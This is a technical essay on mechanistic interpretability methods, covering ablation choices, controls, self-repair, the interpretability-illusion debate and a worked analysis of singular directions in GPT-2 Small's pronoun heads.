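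The toy head with two answers shows how much the choice matters. It writes 5.0 along SV0 and +2 along SV1 when the answer is A, and 5.2 and −2 when the answer is B. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP adds the two amounts, subtracts 4, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without any edit, the neuron outputs 3 for A and 0 for B, so the rest of the model can use it to tell the answers apart.

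| Edit | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0 |
| SV0 set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| SV0 set to its mean, 5.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| SV0 swapped | 3.2 | 0 |
| SV1 set to zero, which is also its mean | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| SV1 swapped | 0 | 3.2 |

Setting SV0 to zero stops the neuron from activating on both kinds of prompt, so the model loses the distinction between A and B. But SV0 carries almost no information about the answer. It acts as a constant that the neuron's threshold depends on, and the other two edits of SV0 leave the neuron working. Swapping SV1 is the only edit that exchanges the two outputs.

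A direction with a large constant part can therefore look essential when we zero it. The damage may also extend well beyond one neuron, because removing the constant moves the stream to values that the later layers never received in training. If zeroing a direction hurts performance but replacing it with its mean does not, the model depends on the constant part, not the variation around it.

If 90% of the prompts had answer A, the mean along SV1 would be +1.6, and replacing each value with the mean would push every prompt towards A. The prompts should therefore be balanced, but the mean is then 0, which the head never writes along SV1 on a real prompt. A swap avoids this by using a value from another prompt, although that value may never occur alongside the other values it is combined with.

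### Measuring the effect and choosing controls

If L is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers before the edit and L′ is the difference afterwards, the share lost is 1 − L′/L. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, average this share over prompts. The average is 0% if the edit does nothing and above 100% if the model on average favors the wrong answer after the edit. A negative share means the edit made the model more confident in the right answer.

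We should also count how often the edit flips the answer, because when L is close to zero, even a trivial contribution can account for a large share of it. The flip rate alone can miss a real contribution. For example, an edit that lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 1.78 removes half of it, but the model still favours Mary by about 6 to 1.

To tell whether the effect is specific to v, we compare v with random directions that the same head can write in. We make each one by adding up the head's write directions with random weights from a normal distribution and scaling the sum to length 1. Such a direction captures, on average, 1/64 of the squared length of the difference between two writes, so an ordinary swap along it would usually be a much smaller edit. We therefore add the same amount, r − q, along the random direction. We need many random directions because a few unusual ones can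 distort the comparison, as a few unusual sets did when Xu removed random sets of heads.

We also compare swapping along v with swapping the head's whole write, where we replace all of y with the write from the contrasting prompt. If the whole swap removes 30% of the logit difference and swapping along v alone removes 25%, v accounts for most of the head's effect on the task. If swapping along v removes more than the whole swap, either the rest of the write counteracts it or the edit has created a combination that the head never produces.

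### When later layers compensate

An edit can have little effect because later components compensate for it, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small do. Researchers usually call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer of a language model can cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to keep backups. Each removal affected only a small number of later layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair further in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

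Suppose a direction contributes 1.5 to the logit difference by direct attribution, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5. If we repeat the removal while holding every later component's output and the final normalisation at their recorded values, the difference falls by the full 1.5. The gap of 1.0 is the net response of the later components and the normalisation. It includes any compensation and the loss of any use that later layers normally make of the direction, and these effects can partly cancel. Removing the suspected backup components along with the direction helps to separate them.

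Some later layers counteract earlier ones even when nobody has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers often wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. The pattern is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%.

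When Patrawala and colleagues changed how strongly one layer wrote, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. If a layer writes 2 along some direction and the next layer writes −0.6 in response, removing the first write also removes the correction, so the stream changes by 1.4 instead of 2. Patrawala and colleagues found one subspace in which the next layer cancelled changes completely and a smaller one in which it reinforced them. A direct attribution that ignores the next layer could therefore be too large or too small.

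These results are for whole layers, including their MLPs, so they don't measure how much of a particular head's write survives. GPT-2 and the Phi models don't show the pattern, so it is less of a concern for the indirect-object circuit than for work on newer models.

### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

A swap can also change the answer through a signal that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens, and a two-dimensional example is enough to illustrate it.

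Suppose a component has two activations. The first is +1 on prompts of type A and −1 on prompts of type B, but no later component uses it. Makelov and colleagues call this direction disconnected. The second is 0 on every prompt, but changing it would affect later components. They call this direction dormant. Swapping either activation between prompts doesn't change the model's output, because the first has no effect on later components and the second has the same value on both prompts.

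Now swap along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71), from an A prompt into a B prompt. The A activation (1, 0) has an amount of 0.71 along v and the B activation (−1, 0) has −0.71. The edit adds the difference, 1.41, along v:

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

The second activation is now 1, a value it never takes on a real prompt, and the later components respond to it. The prompts differ along the disconnected direction, but the dormant direction affects the output. If the model then gives the answer for A, v will appear to have carried the information.

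The same thing can happen with a head's singular directions. Suppose a head always writes equal amounts along v_1 and v_2, +1 along both for A and −1 along both for B, and a later head reads only the difference between the two amounts, which is 0 on every real prompt. If an analyst replaces only the amount along v_1 in a B prompt with its value from an A prompt, the amounts become +1 and −1, and the later head reads a difference of 2. An analyst can avoid this mistake by checking whether the two amounts are correlated and, if they are, swapping both together.

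Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping activations along it changes the model's predictions as intended. They looked for the signal for which of the two names comes first, searching at the final position in both the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and the residual stream after that layer. They then tested both directions on prompts with new names and sentence templates.

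| What they swapped | Share of logit difference lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers' queries cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

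The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. The direction found in that hidden space lost most of its effect without the part that lies in those dimensions. Swapping all the hidden activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

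The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. The S-inhibition heads write along it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes the name movers' attention. That second direction, which was computed from a gradient rather than found by a search, had a smaller effect. Merullo and colleagues' inhibition directions nearly matched it.

The residual stream is a safer place to intervene because everything earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the edit. Makelov and colleagues also checked that every direction in the stream after layer 8 is read by at least one later component. But a direction can combine a part that the relevant heads ignore with a part that they read but that normally stays constant.

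### The reply to the dormant-pathway argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

Their example is the toy network that Makelov and colleagues used. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. If x is 1 and we replace the third value with the one from a run where x is 5, the output becomes 5, as it should. But if we instead replace only the component along the diagonal of the first two values, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5.

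Wu and colleagues applied the test to the direction of the third value, (0, 0, 1), which is the genuine one. Removing the part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along only this remainder changes it from 1 to 1.8. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would count the genuine direction as an illusion.

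Real inputs rarely vary only in directions that later components read, so a direction can carry the signal the model uses and still overlap with directions that have no effect. Wu and colleagues see nothing wrong with this overlap and describe the supposed illusions as facts about how networks distribute information. Makelov and colleagues partly accept this for the toy network, since rotating its hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of the genuine one. But they reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

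Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence:

- The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In another study, their method flipped about 85% as predicted.
- The share of the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an edit lowers it to 0.5025, the share lost is about 50%, but the model behaves the same.
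- In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction trained on one pair may only have learned to return one answer.

On the second point, Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same signal. If three components each remove half of the logit difference, together they would reverse the answer, though none would flip many answers alone. The example with probabilities near 0.5 is also very different from the indirect-object task, where the average logit difference is about 3.5.

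Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, swapping the direction in the MLP flipped about 4% of answers as predicted, and swapping the one in the residual stream flipped about 70%. The two groups disagree about whether a successful swap shows that the model uses the direction. I think the reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test on its own. It does not explain why swapping the whole MLP fails to reproduce the effect of swapping the direction. The MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel. However, Makelov and colleagues expect to find a direction like this in every MLP between two components that communicate, and they think it implausible that all these MLPs carry cancelling signals.

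The MLP direction arguably meets both conditions for being task-relevant, because it has different coefficients on the two kinds of prompt and changing it moves the model towards the other answer. But to claim that the model uses a direction on ordinary prompts, we also need the comparison with the whole component.

### Effects too small to change the answer

A direction can carry part of the signal a task needs even if intervening on it changes no answers. Wu and colleagues tested individual heads in layer 8 for the name-order signal, and no head alone let them flip any answers as predicted. Intervening on L8H6 and L8H10 together flipped less than 20% of answers as predicted, while intervening on the combined output of all the layer's heads flipped about 48%. Counting flips for one head at a time would have led to the conclusion that none of the heads mattered.

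*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a large study of sign errors in mathematics, gives a clear example of a head that ranks first by attribution but has little effect. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied five models on determinants of 4-by-4 matrices and integration by parts, where the models sometimes write a plus for a minus, or the reverse, and then continue with correct arithmetic. They measured the lead where the model writes the sign, defined as the logit of the sign it wrote minus the logit of the other sign.

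In Qwen-2.5-72B, the head with the highest direct attribution to the wrong sign on determinants was L77H44, which contributed +0.36 on average over 59 errors. On 147 other errors, where the wrong sign led by an average of 5.19, replacing the head's output with its mean reduced the lead by 0.17 and flipped no answers. Setting the output of every head in layer 77 to zero at once also flipped none.

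| Removed from Qwen-2.5-72B | Average change in the lead | Answers flipped, of 147 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of L77H44 (replaced by its mean) | −0.17 | 0 |
| Sign direction in five chosen MLP layers | −2.52 | 24 |
| Sign direction in five random MLP layers | −0.42 | 2.1 on average |

Even if removing the head had lowered the lead by the full 0.36, this would have been only 7% of the drop needed to flip a typical case. The gap between 0.36 and 0.17 could arise because the two figures come from different sets of errors, because later layers compensate, or because replacing the output with its mean keeps the constant part, which the attribution includes. The last explanation probably isn't the main one, since Agarwal and colleagues report that zeroing and mean replacement agreed wherever they tried both.

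Direct attribution overstated the effect of one head and missed the effects of two others. In Phi-4, L36H33 had an attribution of +2.89 on determinants, higher than that of any MLP layer, but zeroing it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect disappeared in a repeat of the experiment. In Gemma-3-27B, two heads in layer 60 had attributions close to zero on integration by parts. Zeroing one lowered the lead by 0.45 on new cases, and zeroing the other raised it by 0.51. Direct attribution cannot detect these effects because the heads act through later MLPs.

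A signal divided among several layers can explain most of the contrast between single layers and the group of five, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign of self-repair. In Qwen, removing the sign direction from the most important MLP layer lowered the lead by just 0.46, and removing it from the next lowered the lead by 0.42. If the effects added up, removing it from five layers could lower the lead by up to 2.14, not far below the 2.52 they observed.

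The random layers are an important control. In Phi-4, removing the sign direction from the chosen layers lowered the lead on determinants by 0.19, while removing it from random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. Without a comparison, a researcher could have mistaken one of those random sets for the circuit.

Agarwal and colleagues also subtracted the direction for "minus" at increasing strength in cases where the model had wrongly written a minus. At the highest strength, this flipped 13 of 14 new integration errors in Llama-3.3-70B. Across all five models, random directions of the same size flipped 1 of 923. In Phi-4, the minus direction flipped only about 4% of answers on each task. On determinants, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits in that model, so even a large subtraction rarely changed the answer.

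In Llama, the same edit broke 131 of 138 correct determinant answers with a minus and none of the 72 correct answers with a plus. The direction therefore represents "minus", whether or not a minus is right. Tests on errors alone could have made it look like a direction that causes mistakes.

### From removing a head's output to transferring it

Suppose a head passes an ablation test and its output clearly differs between tasks. Does it carry the instruction for which computation to perform? Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Four tests ask progressively more of a head:

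- For necessity, Quirke set the head's output to zero at every position and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. The fall had to be larger for one kind of question than for the others.
- For decodability, a simple classifier had to recover the type of question from the head's output.
- For reversal, Quirke removed the head's output and then restored it at some positions in the same prompt, to see how much of the damage this repaired.
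- For transfer, Quirke took the head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation and inserted it into a similar prompt that asks for another. To pass, it had to move the model towards the first computation more than the controls did.

The controls for transfer matter most. The first inserts output from a differently worded prompt that asks for the same computation as the receiving prompt. The second inserts output from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation, and the third makes a random change of the same size. If these controls raise the score as much as the real transfer does, the output carries something other than the computation.

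Qwen's heads for time arithmetic, such as adding hours to a clock time, seemed a promising case. Removing the five most selective heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these questions and by at most 0.486 on any other type. The type of question could be read from the heads Quirke selected. Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 6%, so the head affects the answer mainly while the model reads the question.

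Quirke then moved the output of L0H0 from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Moving output from a prompt with the same computation as the receiving one raised the corresponding score by more, 1.338, and the scores of unrelated wrong answers rose too. The head's output seems to carry a broad mixture of information about the prompt, and it does not switch the model between addition and subtraction.

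None of the heads that passed the first three tests in Quirke's main comparison passed the fourth. The transfer had almost no effect for some heads, and for others it moved the model the wrong way or had no more effect than the controls.

Quirke decomposed the recorded outputs of L14H15 in Qwen, rather than its W_OV matrix, and found that singular directions SV2 to SV5 responded to ordering across numbers, letters, dates and times. Adding this signal at layer 18 raised the log-probability of the intended answer by up to 0.222, and stronger edits had larger effects. But the edit changed no answers on ten prompts chosen because the model was nearly undecided on them, and the controls with the same answer moved by similar amounts. An effect that grows steadily with the size of the edit is therefore not enough to show that a direction selects the answer.

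Quirke notes that the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type. Passing the test also requires more than relevance to a single task. A direction that makes name movers avoid the first name matters for the indirect-object task even if it is useless elsewhere.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the information, either. To check the method, Quirke inserted into Qwen a vector already known to represent a task. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task unclear, but it never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

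## A worked example: pronoun heads in GPT-2 Small

In the pronoun task, GPT-2 Small must complete a prompt such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", or with "she" if the name is usually a woman's. Mathwin and colleagues designed the task in 2023. Ahmad and colleagues later published singular values, token lists, coefficients and interventions for several heads on this task, so we can follow the same few directions through most of the procedure.

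An automated search had already suggested which heads write the pronoun. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that tests the connections between a model's components one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. On 100 pronoun prompts, L4H3 and L6H0 carried information about the name to the word "is", where MLP 7 processed it. At the end of the prompt, L9H7 and L10H9 then read from "is" and wrote in favour of the right pronoun. MLPs 10 and 11 had the largest direct effect on the output, so we should not expect L9H7 and L10H9 to explain the whole answer.

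### What each direction writes

Ahmad and colleagues decomposed W_OV for each head, with the extra row for the biases, and multiplied the write directions by the unembedding. They call the resulting set of token scores a "logit receptor". They then averaged the coefficients separately over prompts that call for "he" and prompts that call for "she".

For SV0 of L11H7, the coefficient averaged 0.755 on "he" prompts and 0.774 on "she" prompts. Multiplying by the singular value, 22.07, gives writes of 16.7 and 17.1. The table shows the same calculation for all eight listed directions.

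| Direction | σ | Some top tokens | Written for "he" | Written for "she" | Difference | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H7 SV0 | 22.07 | herself, Her, her | 16.7 | 17.1 | 0.4 | 0.00001 |
| L10H9 SV0 | 9.15 | her, she, She | −2.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| L10H9 SV1 | 7.87 | her, she, herself | −1.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 0.82 |
| L9H7 SV1 | 8.87 | His, his, He | 1.0 | −4.0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| L11H8 SV6 | 6.52 | his, His, him | 0.9 | −2.7 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
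| L9H7 SV0 | 9.23 | their, Their, they | −3.1 | −1.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| L11H8 SV23 | 4.32 | their, Their, THEY | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.87 |
| L6H3 SV30 | 4.64 | they, They, Them | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

SV0 of L11H7 has by far the largest singular value in the table, a very clear token list, and the largest write, nearly three times the next largest. But it writes almost the same amount whether the answer is "he" or "she". The difference of 0.4 is about one standard deviation of the write within either group of prompts, so the two groups overlap heavily.

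For SV0 of L10H9 and SV1 of L9H7, the groups are about 20 standard deviations apart. L10H9 writes towards "her" on "she" prompts and away from it on "he" prompts. L9H7 writes slightly towards "his" on "he" prompts and strongly away from it on "she" prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues describe SV0 of L11H7 as encoding variance without distinguishing the two genders. Their figures support the claim that it doesn't distinguish the genders, but not the claim that it encodes variance. With equal numbers of both prompts, the variance of the write is about 0.2 along this direction and about 18 along SV0 of L10H9. SV0 of L11H7 is dominant by singular value and mean write, but not by variance.

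The constant write may come from the biases, since the decomposition includes them. We could check this by looking at the size of the bias entry in u_0. Ahmad and colleagues also divide each layer's output bias equally among its twelve heads. If SV0 of L11H7 comes mostly from this shared bias, the other heads in layer 11 should have a similar singular direction.

### How the masks work

Ahmad and colleagues looked for the directions that matter by learning a mask, a number between 0 and 1, for every singular direction in the model. They ran the model on an original prompt and on a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, then used the masks to mix the two. If c_k is the coefficient on the original prompt and c̃_k the coefficient on the corrupted one, direction k writes

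σ_k [m_k c_k + (1 − m_k) c̃_k] v_k.

A mask of 1 keeps the original write and a mask of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. Training leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the masks to reduce

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σ_k m_k.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions p_M are from the original predictions p and is zero when they are identical. The second term penalizes open masks, with λ = 0.00015.

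We can rearrange the write as

σ_k c̃_k v_k + m_k σ_k (c_k − c̃_k) v_k.

Only the second part depends on the mask, and it is zero if the two coefficients are equal. The mask then has no effect on the predictions, but a smaller mask still reduces the penalty, so training pushes the mask to 0.

Suppose the original prompt calls for "he" and the corrupted one for "she". With average coefficients, L11H7 writes 17.1 − 0.4m along its SV0, so closing the mask (m from 1 to 0) changes the value from 16.7 to 17.1. L10H9 writes 6.0 − 8.5m along its SV0, so closing the mask changes the value from −2.5 to 6.0, and later components receive the signal for the wrong pronoun.

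A mask therefore measures how much the model's output depends on the difference between a direction's original and corrupted coefficients, not the direction's total contribution. The mask doesn't change the part of the coefficient that both prompts share, so a direction with a mask near 0 can still have a large effect on every prompt.

This is deliberate. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, used the same mixture to learn masks for the connections between components. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, applied the mixture to whole layers, heads and neurons. They argue that using corrupted values identifies the components that distinguish the right behaviour from the wrong one.

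The choice of corrupted prompt determines which difference the mask measures. Bhaskar and colleagues insert a random name from the dataset into the same sentence, so many pairs will have two names of the same gender. Ahmad and colleagues started from these data and added examples. Other studies use a neutral prompt, such as "That person is such a good friend, isn't" in *APP* (2025), which matches "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" in length. If L11H7 wrote along SV0 after any name but not after "That person", the neutral prompt would probably give this direction a much higher mask than a random name would.

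The masks don't simply follow the differences in the table either. SV30 of L6H3 has a mask of 1 although its difference is slightly smaller than that of L11H7's SV0. One reason may be that many later components can read what L6H3 writes in layer 6 and amplify it, while only the MLP comes after L11H7 in the last layer. The penalty is also so small that a direction can keep a mask of 1 even if it improves the predictions only very slightly.

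A direction can also get a low mask because another direction supplies the same signal. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained their edge masks with 12 random seeds, the circuits matched the model's predictions about equally well, but any two of them typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how often a given singular direction keeps its mask across seeds. The nearly equal coefficients are enough to explain the low mask on L11H7's SV0.

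### Swapping the coefficients

To test whether the gendered directions affect the answer, Ahmad and colleagues replaced their coefficients on each "he" prompt with the averages from "she" prompts, and vice versa. They also multiplied the resulting change in the write by up to 20. In the table, the logit difference is the right pronoun's logit minus the wrong one's, and the flip rate covers only prompts where the model originally chose the right pronoun.

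| Directions swapped | Prompts | Logit difference before | After the swap | After a doubled swap | Flipped by the swap | Flipped by the doubled swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gendered | "he" | 2.53 | −1.10 | −3.82 | 83.5% | 100% |
| All gendered | "she" | 2.84 | 1.01 | −1.73 | 4.7% | 67.0% |
| Masculine | "he" | 2.53 | 0.60 | −0.44 | 8.9% | 43.0% |
| Feminine | "she" | 2.84 | 2.05 | 0.35 | 2.8% | 12.3% |

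Without amplification, the full swap flipped most "he" answers but very few "she" answers. It lowered the logit difference by 3.63 on "he" prompts and by only 1.83 on "she" prompts. These drops should be almost equal, because the average vector added to the "she" prompts is the negative of the one added to the "he" prompts, and only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. The lower flip rate on "she" prompts therefore may not mean that the model favours "she" more strongly.

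Doubling the swap had nearly the same additional effect on both groups, 2.72 and 2.74. If the plain swap had had as large an effect as doubling it added, it would have left logit differences of −0.19 on "he" prompts and 0.10 on "she" prompts. The reported values both differ from these by 0.91 in favour of "she". The same calculation for the masculine and feminine swaps gives discrepancies of 0.89 and 0.91, again in favour of "she".

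The changes in the final normalisation are too small to explain this, since the masculine swap still has an effect of about 1.0 per step when amplified ten times. More likely, one of the two calculations includes a constant that the other leaves out. The shift β in the final normalisation is a plausible candidate, because it adds a fixed amount to the difference between two logits. If so, most of the contrast between 83.5% and 4.7% is an artefact, and a plain swap leaves the model about evenly divided between "he" and "she" in both groups.

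The change in logit difference from the plain to the doubled swap is a better measure of the effect because a constant cancels out. The logit for "he" is 2.53 higher than the logit for "she" on "he" prompts and 2.84 lower on "she" prompts, a gap of 5.37. The swap moves the logit difference by about 2.7, which is half of that gap. The gendered directions therefore supply roughly half of the signal that reaches the logits directly. MLPs 10 and 11 are obvious candidates for much of the rest.

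The feminine and masculine directions also seem to contribute separately, since their effects of 1.70 and 1.04 add up to the effect of the full swap. But Ahmad and colleagues swapped directions only in groups, so they did not measure the effect of any single direction.

### What amplification adds

Ahmad and colleagues claim that their interventions flip pronoun predictions with perfect accuracy. This required doubling the swap on "he" prompts and multiplying it by five on "she" prompts, though they did not test factors of three or four. With a factor of 20, the wrong pronoun led by more than 40 logits on average, compared with a normal lead of less than 3 for the right one. Such results show which way a direction pushes the logits, but the model never writes nearly this much along it on real prompts.

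The results for the doubled swap on "she" prompts also show why we should look at both the logit difference and the flip rate. "He" led "she" by an average of 1.73, with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it must have led on nearly every prompt. But the model changed its answer from "she" to "he" in only 67% of cases. In most of the others, some third token must have had the highest logit.

Amplification can work against the intended change. The model had predicted "he" on a few "she" prompts (probably six, judging by the percentages), and a large amplified swap that should have favoured "he" turned a third of these predictions into "she". The edit multiplies the gap between the target average and the prompt's own coefficient. If a name already produces a more masculine coefficient than the average for "he" prompts, the edit moves it back towards "she", and a factor of 20 makes this movement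 20 times as large.

### Only the direct path

Ahmad and colleagues added each change to the final residual stream, after all the heads and MLPs had run, so their test covers only the direct path from the write to the logits. Direct logit attribution would give the same result without an intervention, apart from the small effect of the final normalisation. Any other vector that changed the difference between the two pronouns' logits by the same amount would also have produced the same result.

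This matters most for L9H7. A change to its write in layer 9 would pass through that layer's MLP and layers 10 and 11, which might amplify or cancel it. To include these effects, we would have to edit the write at L9H7's output and then run the rest of the model. Random directions from the head's write space and a swap of its whole write would be useful controls, but the published results include neither.

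The swaps allow a rough estimate of what SV0 of L11H7 contributes. The writes along the two masculine directions in the first table differ by 8.6 in total between the answers, and swapping the masculine directions had an effect of 1.04 logits. For the two feminine directions, the figures are 14.4 and 1.70. If the swapped directions are the four in the table, both pairs give about 0.12 logits per unit written.

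At that rate, the difference of 0.4 along L11H7's SV0 would amount to only 0.05 logits. But the head's average write of 16.9 along that direction would add about 2 logits in favour of "she" on every prompt. Removing that write would raise the average lead of "he" on "he" prompts from 2.5 to about 4.5, and cut the lead of "she" on "she" prompts from 2.8 to about 0.8. The model would then give the wrong pronoun on many more "she" prompts, even though this direction carries almost no information about which pronoun is right.

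The estimate assumes that L11H7's SV0 separates "she" from "he" as well as the other directions do. It may not, because a direction with "her" and "herself" at the top of its token list can also raise "he". We could check this from the weights alone by calculating v_0 · (w_she − w_he). If the result is large, we should compare setting the write to zero with replacing it with its mean, which ought to change very little. The mask replaces the write with a nearly equal one, so it can't show what happens when we remove the constant part.

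### How much of the model the masks preserve

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their masks to the indirect-object task and to a greater-than task, in which the model sees the year an event began and has to complete a later year. They count a direction as kept if its mask is above 0.01. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and full models have the same top prediction, as in Bhaskar and colleagues.

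| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |

These percentages include directions in the MLPs and in W_QK as well as the heads' write directions. The pronoun task has the best results on every measure. On the indirect-object task, masking preserves most of the model's accuracy but changes its top prediction on nearly a quarter of the prompts.

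The exact match of 0.33 on the greater-than task is low, perhaps partly because many years are acceptable, so a small change in probabilities can change which one ranks first. Bhaskar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how the circuit and the full model rank all 100 possible two-digit endings. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether the masks preserve the model's behaviour on this task.

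The result shows that 9% of the directions carry most of the difference between the two prompts. In W_OV and the MLPs, the remaining directions still write their values from the corrupted prompt. Those values include everything the two prompts have in common, which the masked model still depends on, so the result doesn't show that the other 91% are unnecessary.

Ahmad and colleagues also state that their chosen directions give a much lower KL divergence than the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection, but the appendix they cite contains no figures for either comparison. L11H7 shows that a large singular value can be a poor guide, but one direction can't show how the chosen directions compare with those with the largest singular values across the model. A fair test would need to keep the same number of directions in each case and treat the discarded ones the same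 way.

### Attention directions in the name movers

The best-known examples from the same work concern L9H6, a name mover in the indirect-object circuit. Ahmad and colleagues number its directions from 1 and give three of them distinct roles. Direction 1 responds to the first token of the prompt. Direction 7 separates names (average score +3.52) from verbs such as "went" and "gave" (−4.44). Direction 28 responds strongly to names, and often more to the first mention than to a repetition.

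All three are directions of W_QK, so they describe where L9H6 attends, not what it writes. The seventh direction of W_QK has no special connection to the seventh direction of W_OV, because the two matrices are decomposed separately. A head could find a name using several W_QK directions and then raise that name's logit by writing along quite different ones. For the name movers, Ahmad and colleagues published masks for the W_OV directions but no token lists or coefficients.

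The masks on W_QK also mean something different. Ahmad and colleagues leave out the corrupted values here, because mixing two sets of attention scores in one softmax could produce misleading attention. Closing a mask therefore removes the term altogether, so a constant contribution can matter unless it adds the same amount to every position's score.

A direction can have a clear role and still have a mask near zero. On the greater-than task, one W_QK direction of L9H1 scored the year's last two digits highest on 90.9% of prompts, but its mask was 0.00003. Two other directions of the same head scored those digits highest on at least 99.8% of prompts and had masks of 1, so the first direction was probably redundant.

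The evidence for another proposed role is weaker. In L10H0, one direction scores the indirect object higher in 54–59% of cases. Ahmad and colleagues say this closely matches the model's success rate, but they report 79% accuracy for the full model, and choosing between the two names at random would give 50%.

### Later readers and features

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they consider each matrix separately and may miss interactions between components. For the pronoun heads, we could test for these interactions by passing L9H7's writes through the query, key and value weights of the heads in layers 10 and 11, and by running the later MLPs with and without those writes. MLPs 10 and 11 are the most important to test because they have large direct effects in the ACDC circuit. They may produce their own gender signal or strengthen the one from the heads.

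Ahmad and colleagues also did not compare their directions with learned features, although Kissane and colleagues had already trained sparse autoencoders on every attention layer of GPT-2 Small. L10H9 would be a good head to start this comparison with. Its SV0 and SV1 both favour feminine pronouns, and their coefficients rise and fall together between the two kinds of prompt. The difference between its average writes for "she" and "he" is about 8.5 along v_0 and 5.9 along v_1, so the part of the gender signal in the plane of these two directions points about 35 degrees away from v_0. An autoencoder might represent this part as one feature that lies between the two singular directions. Swapping both coefficients together, as Ahmad and colleagues did, is safer than treating the two directions as separate mechanisms.

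| Step | L11H7 SV0 | L10H9 SV0 and L9H7 SV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the weights | Largest singular value of the eight, 22.07 | 9.15 and 8.87 |
| Label with tokens | Feminine pronouns | Feminine pronouns for L10H9, masculine for L9H7 |
| Measure the writes | Largest average write, about 16.9 | Much smaller writes whose sign depends on the answer |
| Compare the two answers | Difference of 0.4 | Differences of 8.5 and 5.0 |
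| Learn masks | Near 0, because the coefficients are nearly equal | 1 for both |
| Calculate the effect on the logits | Not published; possibly about 2 logits towards "she" on every prompt | Published only for groups of directions, which supply about half of the gender signal |
| Intervene at the head's own output | Not done | Not done |
| Look for later readers | Not done; only MLP 11 comes after this head | Not done |
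| Compare with learned features | Not done | Not done |
| Verdict | Dominant by singular value and mean write, but hardly separates the answers; its constant effect is untested | Good candidates for task-relevant directions, with a direct effect shown only as part of a group |
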